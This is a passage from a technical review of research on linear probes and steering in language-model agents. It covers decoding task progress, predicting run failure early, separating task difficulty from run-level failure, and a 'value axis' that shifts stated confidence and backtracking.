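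Merzouk and colleagues also tested each probe on datasets other than its own. Probes trained on natural language had lower error than always guessing the target dataset's median in 29 of 44 cases, including 10 of the 18 in which the target was synthetic counting. Probes trained on counting did so in only 2 of 28 cases, both from counting up to counting down. The first version of the paper claims that the Llama probe trained on OpenThoughts beats the median guess on every other dataset, but on GSM8K its average error was 108 tokens, compared with 70 for the median guess. Successful transfers were often modest. On counting up, the same probe had an error of 100 tokens, which was better than the median guess but about three times the error of a probe trained on that task.

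In the first version, Merzouk and colleagues also show five answers in which the estimate jumps when the model retracts something it wrote. In one, the model writes an answer and then "Wait", and the predicted number of remaining tokens rises from 71 to 277, which could not happen in a countdown. But the true number was 802, and the examples come from the answers with the largest errors, so they can't show how often such jumps happen, or whether the estimate rises more at a retraction than at other words in equally long answers.

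### How well a clock would score

The main objection to progress probes is that a token's relative position in a trace can be guessed from its absolute position and the typical trace length. Suppose that a third of all traces have 800 tokens, a third have 1,000 and a third have 1,200. A predictor with no information about the problem or the work could divide each token's position by 1,000 and cap the result at 1. Its mean absolute error would be 0.10 on the short traces, zero on the middle ones and 0.08 on the long ones, or about 0.06 overall, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

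Hidden states contain the two quantities needed to calculate what fraction of a response is complete. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how models follow instructions about length, reports that a running count of the tokens so far can be decoded from the second layer onwards. The prompt's last hidden state provides an estimate of the total. A linear probe can't divide the count by the total, but a weighted sum of the two can approximate the fraction over a limited range of lengths.

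Judging by their figures, Merzouk and colleagues' probes do more than count down from the median answer length. Until it reaches zero, such a countdown is wrong at every token by the difference between the answer's length and the median. On GSM8K, this difference averages 59 tokens per answer for Llama, compared with 37 for the probe's error, though the comparison is rough because the second figure gives long answers more weight. Typical length still matters a good deal, since the probe's error was 20 to 30 tokens for GSM8K answers of ordinary length and 80 to 130 for answers of 400 to 460 tokens.

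Eisenstadt and colleagues report no baseline that predicts progress from position alone. They do show that the progress vector's error stays low across traces of different lengths. A position-based baseline that assumed one typical length for every trace couldn't achieve this, but one that estimated each trace's length from the question might.

### Controls for position and length

The most direct control is to test how well position alone predicts progress. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues used a probe that sorts tokens into ten progress bins and compared it with estimates based on position and average trace length. On traces of ordinary length, these estimates often performed nearly as well as the probe. The researchers acknowledge that their labels partly reflect position and expected length.

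Position explains less in some other tasks. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) uses probes to identify what operation a model is performing at each point in its reasoning, such as extracting facts or stating the final answer. Position alone helped identify these operations, but hidden states did better for every operation in all three models. By contrast, no probe in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil and Belkhiter, 2026) located the step where a solution went wrong more accurately than a rule based only on the trace's length.

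Long traces held out from training are a harder test, because a probe that learned only to count tokens on traces of ordinary length would reach 100% much too early on them. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues held out every trace longer than 16,000 tokens, and their probes did considerably worse on these.

Matching traces by length is useful when the traces differ in how much work has been done. If all traces have 1,000 tokens, a token's position determines its relative position exactly, so a clock that tracks only position would predict relative position perfectly. A researcher could compare two agents at step 15 of 20, one with three requirements met and the other with one. A clock gives both 0.75, so any consistent difference in the probe's output must come from something else. In the first version of their paper, Merzouk and colleagues write that a stronger claim about retractions would need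 a length-matched comparison.

Another way to control for length is to subtract its effect from the hidden states before fitting the probe. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) subtracts the effects of response length, question source and number of answer options. A probe that had distinguished types of reasoning with 100% accuracy then did no better than chance. This control can be too strict for a progress probe, because real progress also rises with length and the subtraction may remove it.

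A different problem is that a powerful probe can learn almost any labels, and control labels address this. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced control tasks, whose labels a probe has to learn by itself because the representation doesn't encode them. A probe is selective if it does much better on the real task than on the control task. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than larger networks of similar accuracy. This is one reason to use low-capacity probes, and Eisenstadt, Merzouk, Raaschou-Jensen and their colleagues all used linear ones.

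In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a shuffled-label control on π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images, the robot's joint readings and an instruction. They trained probes to predict the share of time remaining. Probes of many sizes fitted the true labels much better than shuffled ones, so they were not just memorising. But shuffling also breaks the link between label and position, so a probe that read only position would pass this test too. A stricter test would shuffle labels only among tokens at the same absolute position. A position-only probe would then fit the true and shuffled labels equally well.

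Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested their linear probe, which explained 95% of the variance in remaining time, by changing the instruction but not the images. When they replaced "put the pear onto the plate" with "put the apple onto the plate", the probe's output hardly changed, although the robot in the recording was still moving the pear. They then trained a new probe on such altered instructions, labelled as no progress. This probe responded to the change, but it explained only 33% of the variance under the original instructions. It may have learned to detect a mismatch between the instruction and the scene rather than to measure progress on the new task.

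### When the agent is stuck in a loop

A probe can predict the number of remaining steps perfectly and still not measure how much of the task remains. At step 15 of 20, the office agent has taken 75% of its steps and met two of its four requirements. Suppose it instead gets stuck after step 15 and keeps reopening the contracts folder until the software stops it at step 60. At step 45 it has again taken 75% of its steps and has still met only two requirements. A perfect probe's prediction would fall steadily during the loop, from 45 remaining steps at step 15 to 15 at step 45, even though the agent met no further requirements.

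The studies of language models offer little guidance on such cases. Eisenstadt et al. and Merzouk et al. fitted their probes only to texts that the model finished before the token limit, which excludes endless loops. Their probes also measure progress through a single piece of writing, and the office agent could be three tokens from the end of a command while it still has five steps of the task left.

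Bhardwaj and colleagues built an alarm that compares a probe's estimate of the time remaining with an estimate based on elapsed time. If a robot's task usually takes 100 time steps, the elapsed-time estimate at step 60 is that 0.40 of the total remains. If the robot has been stuck since step 30 and the probe's estimate is still 0.70, the gap of 0.30 can trigger a warning. When they disturbed the robot's camera images with blur, noise, colour shifts or obstructions, the probe's estimate stopped advancing. On tasks left out of the detector's development, the alarm separated disturbed runs from normal ones with an AUC of 0.85.

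This works partly because π0.5 receives the current images and no record of earlier steps, so it can't count them. A language-model agent's context usually grows with every repeated command. If its probe relies on position in the context, the estimate will keep rising during a loop and the alarm won't go off, so a developer would need to test the alarm on runs known to contain loops.

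## Probes for whether an agent is on course to succeed

To predict whether a run will succeed, a developer can train a probe on the outcome instead of the number of steps. They record many complete runs, collect a hidden state at each step and label it 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. A probe fitted to these labels estimates the value of each state, which is the probability of success from that point. For the office agent at step 15, this probability is about 0.1.

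These labels require no extra annotation where the environment already scores each run, but they are coarse. All 20 steps of the failed office run get a 0, including the ten before the agent deleted the contract.

### Stopping hopeless runs early

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used outcome probes to save computation. Their agents shopped on WebShop and played TextCraft, a text game in which the agent crafts items from multi-stage recipes. For each of three small models, they recorded 800 runs in each environment. They fitted a separate probe for each of the first six rounds, where a round is one action and its result. The probe takes the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action and predicts whether the run will fail. They scored each run only with probes that had not been trained on the same task.

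On TextCraft, the AUC after one round was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. The signal came later on WebShop, where the AUC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 at round 1 to 0.896 at round 3, and the signal for Llama-3.2-3B became informative only after round 2. Each AUC covers only the runs still going at that round, so part of a rise may come from a change in which runs remain.

After each of the six rounds, the software compares the probe's failure score with a threshold and stops the run if the score is too high. The serious error is stopping a run that would have succeeded, so Ruan and colleagues set a target for recall, the share of would-be successful runs that pass all six checks. Recall depends partly on whether the checks stop the same successful runs, so limiting each check's errors separately doesn't determine it. If two checks each pass 98% of successful runs, together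 they pass 98% when they stop the same runs and 96% when they stop different ones.

They therefore search for a good combination of minimum pass rates. Each of the six checks can have one of six rates, which gives 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. For each combination, they set the thresholds on a fifth of the tasks and simulate the checks on another fifth. They keep the combination that saves the most tokens while recall stays at least two points above the target, and test it on the remaining tasks. The table compares these six checks with the best single check.

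| Environment and model | Tokens saved at 90% recall: one check | Six checks | Tokens saved at 95% recall: one check | Six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 25.8% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 10.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 14.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 8.0% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 1.1% | 13.6% |
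| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 3.8% | 41.5% |

The figures are averages over 20 random splits of the tasks, and results vary a lot between splits. The 41.5% in the last row, for example, has a standard deviation of 15.8 points. At 90% recall, the software stops one in ten of the runs that would have succeeded.

A developer who needs a guarantee can test the chosen checks on new successful runs. If the true recall is ρ, the chance that n successful runs all pass is ρⁿ. Even if they do all pass, the developer can be 95% confident only that

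ρ ≥ 0.05^(1/n)

With 114 successful runs this limit is 0.974, and a guarantee of 0.99 takes 299. A better probe doesn't reduce these numbers.

Ruan and colleagues also tried a monitor that used no hidden states, only five easily computed features, such as the probability of the words in the agent's action, the length of the text and the number of earlier error messages. On WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, this monitor saved 9.9% of tokens at 95% recall, compared with 41.6% for the probe. Adding the five features to the probe did not improve it. The hidden states therefore contain predictive information that these features lack, though it might also be recoverable from the whole transcript.

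The savings don't account for the compute used to generate the training data. If a developer has to generate 800 labelled runs first and the checks then save 45% of each later run, it takes about 1,800 later runs to recover that compute, not counting the compute used to extract the hidden states.

### Hard tasks and runs that have gone wrong

A probe can predict failure well without detecting that anything has gone wrong in the current run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks from the web framework Django. The same agent attempted each task ten times. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gave every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second, would separate most of the failures from the successes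 without using any information from the runs.

AUC compares every failed run with every successful one. There are ten of each, so there are 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success is on the easy one. The predictor ranks all of these correctly.
- In one pair it is the other way round, and the predictor is wrong.
- In 18 pairs, both runs are attempts at the same task. The scores are equal, and each tie counts as half.

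The AUC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. Among attempts at the same task it is exactly 0.5, so the predictor cannot help decide which of the ten attempts to stop.

In general, the AUC over all runs is a weighted average:

A_all = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_across

A_within covers pairs of attempts at the same task by the same model, A_across covers all other pairs, and w is the share of pairs that A_within covers. In the Django example w is 0.18, but it shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. For one agent that attempted 500 tasks ten times each, w was 0.00068, so raising A_within from 0.5 to a perfect 1.0 with everything else unchanged would raise the overall AUC by only about 0.0003.

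Testing on new tasks prevents a probe from memorising particular tasks, but it doesn't remove this problem, because a new task can still resemble hard tasks in the training data. TextCraft's runs came from 100 tasks with eight attempts each, so at most 1% of the pairs behind Ruan and colleagues' round-1 results compare two attempts at the same task. They don't report a separate score for those pairs.

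Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested hidden-state probes on runs that Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected for *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*. Two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B, had attempted each of 500 software tasks ten times. The probes used the hidden state after one, three, five or ten turns, and again no task appeared in both training and test data. The baseline used only the number of tokens so far, its logarithm and the number of turns.

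For Laguna, the baseline's overall AUC was higher than the best probe's by 0.071, 0.093, 0.055 and 0.029 after one, three, five and ten turns. But the baseline's AUC within tasks was only 0.502 to 0.503, which is close to chance. This is expected after one turn, when much of the text is the task description, which is the same in all ten attempts.

The hidden-state probes did hardly better within tasks, with an average AUC of 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen, although the hidden states encoded the software project and the length of the text almost perfectly. For Laguna, the test had enough data to rule out a within-task AUC of about 0.554 or more, but a smaller effect is possible. The test left out Laguna's runs of more than 16,000 tokens for lack of memory.

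Single reasoning traces show the same pattern. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, closely reconstructed a published probe that predicts from a trace's first tokens whether the answer will be correct. After four tokens, its AUC was 0.849 across all problems but 0.496, about chance, among traces for the same problem. On 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of each problem's difficulty that ignored the trace reached an AUC of 0.873.

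### When a run does reveal its own failure

Even with these results, Ruan and colleagues' probes may detect more than difficulty. On WebShop, the shopping request is the same at rounds 1 and 3, so a probe that responded only to the request should do about equally well at both. With Qwen3-1.7B, something that appeared between those rounds seems to have improved the prediction. It could be a mistake by the agent or a property of the task, such as search results with no suitable product. Within-task scores would help to separate the two.

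The agents also differ. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied text-based predictors to 17 models and found failures easier to predict for weaker ones. The within-task AUC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Ruan and colleagues' agents have 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, so their runs may well contain early signs of failure that a stronger agent's runs lack. If so, early probes will be less useful for stronger agents.

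For some models, failures also become easier to predict as a run goes on. In 63,657 coding runs by three older Llama models, the within-task AUC of a text-based predictor rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. For a stronger coding model, the AUC stayed at chance for twenty turns.

A signal can be real but still too weak to act on. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many tasks the agent solved. Using a text-based monitor to stop runs early did not increase that number. They estimate that a monitor would need a within-task AUC of about 0.93 to help with a budget of 5 million tokens, or 0.84 with 10 million. Ruan and colleagues measured only the tokens saved and did not test whether spending them on new attempts would solve more tasks.

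Information about difficulty was much more useful for choosing which tasks to attempt. With 2 million tokens, Qwen solved about 167 tasks when the software ranked them by Laguna's success rates and by their token use, compared with 53 when it went through them in turn. The token counts came from recorded Qwen runs, so a developer without such runs would have to estimate them.

### Predicting success before the model writes anything

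A probe applied at the end of the prompt can estimate how hard the task is for the model, but it can't detect a run going wrong, because the run hasn't started. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) fitted such probes on maths and programming questions. One of their models, GPT-OSS-20B, has three settings for how much it reasons before answering. The table shows how well different predictors anticipated whether the majority of five answers to a maths question would be correct.

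| Reasoning setting | Accuracy of the model | Linear probe (AUC) | Probe with an extra layer (AUC) | Length of the question (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

The linear probe became less accurate as the model reasoned more. The larger probe recovered at the high setting, and Lugoloobi and colleagues take this as a sign that the information is still there in a less linear form. But the AUCs are averages over three sets of questions. One set has only 30 questions, and the model failed just two of them at the high setting.

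A larger test gives firmer evidence that the signal weakens. On 2,975 competition questions, the rank correlation between the linear probe's prediction and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 at the low setting to 0.40 at the high one. The larger probe's correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.11. Another explanation is that with longer reasoning, more of the outcome depends on what the model writes after the probe's prediction.

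A linear probe could still predict how hard the same questions are for secondary-school students, with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.84 at every setting. So the hidden states still encode human difficulty, even as that difficulty becomes a worse predictor of the model's own failures.

Like the task rankings, these predictions are useful for allocating work. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to send each question to one of five combinations of model and reasoning setting. On one set of maths questions, this routing matched the accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost.

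### Labels for single steps

Because outcome labels are coarse, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, estimate value directly at each step of a run. They let the agent continue from that step to the end several times and average the final rewards. In the office agent's run, this estimate would drop at step 11, when the contract disappeared.

They then convert the average reward r to a label of success or failure with conformal prediction, a method that compares a new case with a reference set. Suppose there are 99 reference steps of each kind and the new step has r = 0.8. If 60 of the successful steps have a reward of 0.8 or less, then

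p_success = (60 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.61

If 4 of the failing reference steps have a reward of 0.8 or more, p_failure is (4 + 1) / 100 = 0.05. A step counts as successful if p_success is at least 0.1 and p_failure is below 0.1, and as failing if p_success is below 0.1 and p_failure is at least 0.1. The step in this example counts as successful. If new steps resemble the reference steps, the method mislabels at most 10% of successful steps and at most 10% of failing steps.

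The guarantee covers the labels but not the probe. Steps that fit both reference sets or neither get no label, so the probe's accuracy is measured only on the clearer cases.

Kaur and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe for each step and layer of an agent built on Llama-2-7B. Since each probe covers only one step number, it can't score well by counting steps. On familiar ScienceWorld tasks, accuracy was 83% to 100%. On new tasks, it was at least 92% up to step 6, then fell to 73% to 80% at steps 7 to 9. At step 10, one layer's probe scored 50% and the other three scored 100%, which suggests very few test cases remained. On ALFWorld, accuracy ranged from 60% to 95%.

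These labels are much better than a single outcome for locating where a run went wrong. But they still reflect task difficulty, because a hard task can have a low value from its first step. Comparing the same step across different attempts at one task would show whether the probe detects more than difficulty.

### Falling behind schedule

An alarm can also do without failed runs altogether. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe on successful demonstrations by the robot controller π0.5. The label at time t in a demonstration of length T is

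ζ = 1 − t/T

This is the share of time remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. It doesn't measure the probability of success, the number of completed subgoals or the condition of any object. The alarm score is

s = ζ̂ − (1 − t/μ)

where ζ̂ is the probe's estimate and μ is the average length of a successful run. A high score means that the robot appears to be behind schedule.

In simulation, with 300 successful and 300 failed runs, the monitor's highest score in each run separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.909. The AUC was 0.788 for separating individual moments after a failure from all other moments. With a threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the monitor detected 19% of failures by halfway through the run and 64% by the end. On a real robot, the average AUC for individual moments was 0.78 over six tasks. For pouring coffee beans it was 0.26, worse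 than chance, perhaps because spilled beans take up so little of the image.

Part of this success may come from the time term, t, in the formula. If the probe always output 0.5, s would still rise with t, and any run that lasted unusually long would set off the alarm. Failed runs tend to last longest, because a run counts as failed when the robot hasn't succeeded within the time limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare their alarm with several other monitors, but not with a simple timer.

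The label also limits which failures the alarm can detect. The office agent filed and totalled the invoices at a normal pace after deleting the contract, so such a probe could output a normal 0.25 at step 15.

### Transfer to new tasks and models

Whether a probe works outside its training data depends on how different the new data are. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained probes on three of their six tasks and tested them on the other three, in all 20 possible combinations. In simulation, the AUC for whole runs was 0.900, almost the same as when they trained on all six tasks, but the tasks were similar and used the same robot controller.

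Silva and colleagues found that probes trained on one collection of software tasks also worked on a second one without retraining, though both collections consist of changes to real code and the agent program was the same. No comparable test exists for moving a probe between different kinds of task, such as from shopping to programming. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test transfer from maths to code. Ruan and colleagues refitted their probes and thresholds for every environment, including ALFWorld, where the savings were smaller, at 10.7% of tokens with a 95% recall target for the 7-billion-parameter model.

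Moving a probe between models is harder still, because two models can encode the same property along different directions or have hidden states of different lengths. None of these studies includes such a transfer. Task difficulty is more consistent between models. The success rates of Laguna and Qwen on the same 500 tasks had a correlation of 0.86, so a developer could use one model's results to estimate which tasks are hard for another, without any probe.

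Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, built a monitor that detects when a model is looping, drifting off the subject or stuck, and adds advice to the model's context. Their probe for the Gemma 4 E4B model reached a cross-validated AUC of 0.840, but it was trained on only 35 examples, ten of which showed degraded reasoning. The labels came from the same model's judgements of its own text. When they collected new data, only three of 32 examples were degraded, too few to calculate an AUC.

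The study also trained and tested the probe on overlapping tasks. Its experiments on two smaller models used a text-based monitor instead of the probe, and the monitor's advice didn't improve the answers. So the study shows that such a monitor can be built with few resources, but provides no evidence that its probe would work on other models or new kinds of task.

### A score without a reason

A low score is a reason to look at the run, but it doesn't identify the unmet requirement. Suppose a probe outputs 0.10 for the office agent at step 15. The office manager would get the same number if the contract were missing, if the agent usually failed at closing project files, or if it had misunderstood the request. Depending on the cause, the right response could be to look for another copy of the contract, give the job to a better agent, or explain the request again.

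Some probes predict more specific properties. Silva and colleagues fitted four probes to the hidden states of coding agents, to predict whether the current code parses, passes all its tests, fails fewer tests than at the start, or breaks a test that used to pass. The AUC reached 0.83 for passing all tests and 0.84 for failing fewer tests. A developer can act on a specific prediction, such as that the code probably breaks an existing test.

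Task difficulty can also raise these scores, because code for a hard task is more likely to fail its tests in every attempt. Silva and colleagues' control, which shuffles the labels, doesn't rule this out. They also report that probes can predict the result of edits up to about 25 steps ahead. But each label stays the same until the next edit, and the median run had only two edits in about 52 steps, so the code 25 steps later may often be the code the agent already has.

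A probe for a named property, such as "the signed contract is in the folder", also needs training labels for that property. The office would need many runs in which a person or program had checked the folder. Once a program can do this, the office can run it after every step and get a definite answer. A probe is worth adding only where the check is too slow or expensive to repeat, as a large set of software tests can be.

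## Steering experiments on whether the model uses the progress it encodes

A probe can accurately decode information that the model doesn't use. The office agent's hidden states might encode the deletion simply because the delete command is in its context, even if the layers that determine the next command never use that information. A developer who wants to know why the agent carried on has to find out whether those layers use it.

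In the earlier toy example, the hidden state is h = (2, −1, 0.5) and the probe weights are w = (0.3, 0.1, 0.2). Suppose the model's preference for stopping over continuing is u · h, with u = (0, 2, −1). Adding w to h raises the probe's output by 0.14, from 0.75 to 0.89, but changes the preference by u · w = 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, because the decision depends on a direction orthogonal to the probe's.

Nobody knows u in a real model, so researchers intervene. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs, as Eisenstadt and colleagues did to shorten reasoning. In ablation, they disable part of the model, for example by setting some of its numbers to zero. If behaviour changes, later computation depends on what they altered. If it doesn't, the model may still use the information, because other parts can partly compensate for a disabled one, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023)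 reports for factual recall.

### Building the value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction that represents whether a model is on the right track, which they define as how likely its current strategy is to achieve its goal. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B.

The researchers began with 300 synthetic guessing games. In each game, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as "include a dash", and the user replies only +1 or −1. The player has up to five attempts per paragraph. The player discovers the criterion at a randomly chosen paragraph, from the second to the sixth, and gets every later paragraph right on the first try. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the games in Qwen's style, which let the researchers control when the discovery happened.

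They then took the first paragraph after the discovery. In one example it reads "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The words before the dash come before the criterion is met, and the words after it come afterwards. At each layer, the value axis is

v = average over games of (mean h after − mean h before)

The score of a new text is the average cosine similarity between its hidden states and v. On 25 criteria not used to build the axis, the score separated tokens after the criterion was met from tokens before it with an AUC above 0.95 at layers 21 and 22.

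That result alone is weaker than it looks, because the "after" words always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that encoded only position could also score well. The dash also marks when a requirement is met, which is closer to a completed subgoal than to a probability of success. The case for calling the direction "value" depends on what it does in other tasks.

### Confidence, backtracking and code

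The first of these tasks used 455 questions from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. After Qwen had answered each question, Jiang and colleagues asked it 100 times whether its answer was correct and counted the yes replies. The score just before the reply separated questions with mostly yes replies from the rest with an AUC above 0.75. The AUC measures agreement with the model's stated belief, which may be wrong.

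The score was also lower in solutions where the model backtracked, which it marked with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". The difference remained when comparing stretches of text at the same distance from the start, so length doesn't explain it. The score dropped sharply just before the model backtracked.

Correct solutions to 225 programming problems tended to score higher on the axis than damaged versions, but the size of the gap depended on the damage. Shuffling the lines produced the largest gap, followed by replacing variable names with single letters. Real bugs and syntax errors were harder to distinguish from correct code. Since renaming variables doesn't stop a program from working, the axis must respond partly to how code looks.

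To test whether the axis has a causal role, they steered the model along it at layer 21. Positive steering pushes the hidden state towards high value and negative steering towards low value. They asked the model whether each of 400 unfinished AIME solutions would reach the correct answer. Positive steering produced more "yes" answers and negative steering fewer. When they asked whether the answer would be incorrect, the effect reversed, so the vector doesn't just make the word "yes" more likely. Positive steering also reduced backtracking, and negative steering increased it. In programming, positive steering gave shorter solutions with fewer comments, while negative steering gave long, rambling ones. They measured the length and style of the steered code, but not whether it worked.

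The effect on stated confidence matters most for the choice between text and activations. A single change to the hidden state altered both what the model said about its chances and how readily it changed course. Verbal and latent signals therefore share at least one cause, and a supervisor can't treat them as independent evidence. For example, if an agent's note and a probe are each wrong in 20% of runs, they would be wrong together in 4% of runs if their errors were independent, but could be wrong together in up to 20% if the errors came from the same mistaken estimate inside the model.

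Steering can't prove that the direction represents only progress, or even only expected success. A direction for an assertive style could also produce more optimistic answers, fewer second thoughts and fewer comments. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the axis may include components specific to the guessing games. A stricter test would hold tone fixed and vary the chance of success, for example by comparing two equally confident notes from the office agent, one written before the contract was deleted and one after.

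### A favourite word raises confidence

The axis can also move for reasons unrelated to the task. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen to each pick one arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more probable than a rejected one. The training involved no mention of value, but the share of tests in which the preferred word scored highest on the list rose from 21%, about chance, to 36.2%.

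The effect carried over to unrelated work. When 20 of the trained models were told to use their preferred word in naming things in a program, they wrote fewer lines, comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds), as they had under positive steering. Other words had no such effect, and models trained to avoid a word wrote more when they had to use it.

In one example, a model had to compute the largest product of whole numbers that add up to at most n. With its preferred word, "keyboard", it wrote a brief program that returns n + 1. With the control word, "harmonica", it wrote a longer explanation and a program that returns 2ⁿ. Both programs are wrong. For n = 8, they return 9 and 256, but the correct answer is 18.

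Training can therefore bias a latent signal, just as it can bias a written report. Even ordinary fine-tuning can shift scores on the axis. After fine-tuning on school maths problems, the model's score rose for correct answers to new problems of the same kind, but not for correct answers to problems in a harder maths benchmark. Part of that rise may be justified, since the model may have become better at such problems. But a developer who set an alarm threshold before the fine-tuning would have to recheck it afterwards.

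### Better actions that the agent does not take

Value can also be readable without determining what the agent does. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied action value, the expected result of taking a particular action next. Its three models moved through a 5 × 5 grid with hidden obstacles and shopped on WebShop.

In the grid, the value of a move depends on how far it would leave the agent from the goal, given the obstacles found so far. A linear probe predicts the values of all four moves from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. On WebShop, the researchers sampled 40 continuations to estimate the value of clicking on a product. A second probe compares two products on the same page. Both probes use hidden states from before the model writes anything.

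The table divides decisions by whether the agent chose the better action and whether the probe identified it.

| Environment and model | Both right | Only the agent right | Only the probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 1.8% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 0.2% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 8.3% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
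| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 9.5% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

Luo and colleagues call this mismatch value-policy dissociation, where the policy is how the model chooses actions. On WebShop with the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe was right in 86% of the cases where the agent was wrong and in 83% of the cases where the agent was right. Missing information about value therefore explains few of the agent's errors.

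The third column doesn't quite show that the model "knew better", though. The probe was trained on labelled examples to pick out which features of the hidden state go with a good action, and the model had no such training. The grid agent's prompt also lists every obstacle found so far, so the probe may have done part of the calculation. Luo and colleagues show that the probe does more than measure straight-line distance, because it still ranks moves correctly when an obstacle forces a detour. A linear probe can do little path-finding by itself, so the model had probably done much of the calculation.

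### Directions for reading and for control

Luo and colleagues tested whether a model that encodes the better action can be made to take it by pushing its activations along the probe's direction. This had little effect when they scaled the push to the change in value they wanted. Larger pushes worked at some layers, but not consistently across tasks.

One reason is that the best direction for reading a quantity can differ from the direction in which the hidden state moves when that quantity changes. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first equal to value plus noise and the second equal to the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But when value rises by 1, the hidden state moves by (1, 0). Pushing along (1, −1) also changes the second number, which doesn't depend on value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports a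 similar gap for human values, such as those expressed in questionnaires, where accurate probes gave weaker steering than differences of means.

Luo and colleagues' alternative, Natural Value Transport, learns the second kind of direction. It fits a matrix B so that

Δh ≈ B · Δv

where Δv is a difference in value and Δh is the accompanying difference in hidden states. On WebShop, the differences are between two products on one page. In the grid, they come from two prompts that are identical except that one cell is marked as blocked or free. To favour an action, the researchers choose the desired change in value and add B times that change to the hidden state.

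These edits shifted the models' preferences more consistently, especially in later layers. Neither random vectors of the same size nor scrambled versions of B reproduced the pattern. But marking a cell as blocked changes more than value. The edit could also encode the presence of an obstacle, and Luo and colleagues say their method doesn't assume that only value changes inside the model.

They then used the probe to choose the better action and the edit to push the model towards it throughout a run. In the grid, the 7-billion-parameter model reached the goal on 30 of 100 maps, up from 14. The other two models gained six and nine maps. On WebShop, the average reward rose for all three models, with the largest rise, from 0.358 to 0.452, for the 32-billion-parameter model. Some of the grid gains may come from the software, which replaced any move into a known obstacle or off the map with the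 valid move the probe rated best.

Control was still far from complete. The probe had picked the best move at 98% of the grid states in the earlier test, but the steered 7-billion-parameter agent failed on 70 of 100 maps.

### When words move the agent more than vectors

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used another method to measure the mismatch between what an agent encodes and what it does. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, had to fetch a key and open a door in a 9 × 9 grid. Probes estimated a probability for every possible state of the game. A second model used the agent's choices to estimate the values the agent seemed to place on those states.

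The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best action minus that of the action taken, both calculated under the decoded belief. Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.8 that the agent is in cell A and 0.2 that it is in cell B. Going left is worth 1 from A and 0 from B, and going right is worth 0 from A and 1 from B. Going left then has an expected value of 0.8 and going right has 0.2, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 0.6.

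Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before written reasoning to 0.268 after it. The decoded beliefs became less precise after reasoning, with the probe's accuracy on the agent's exact position falling from 34.8% to 13.1%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made actions more consistent with beliefs but did not make the beliefs more precise.

Part of the fall could be a side effect of the vaguer beliefs. If the probabilities in the example were both 0.5, the gap would be zero whichever way the agent went. The inferred values are also rough. They predicted the agent's choice among four moves only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after it.

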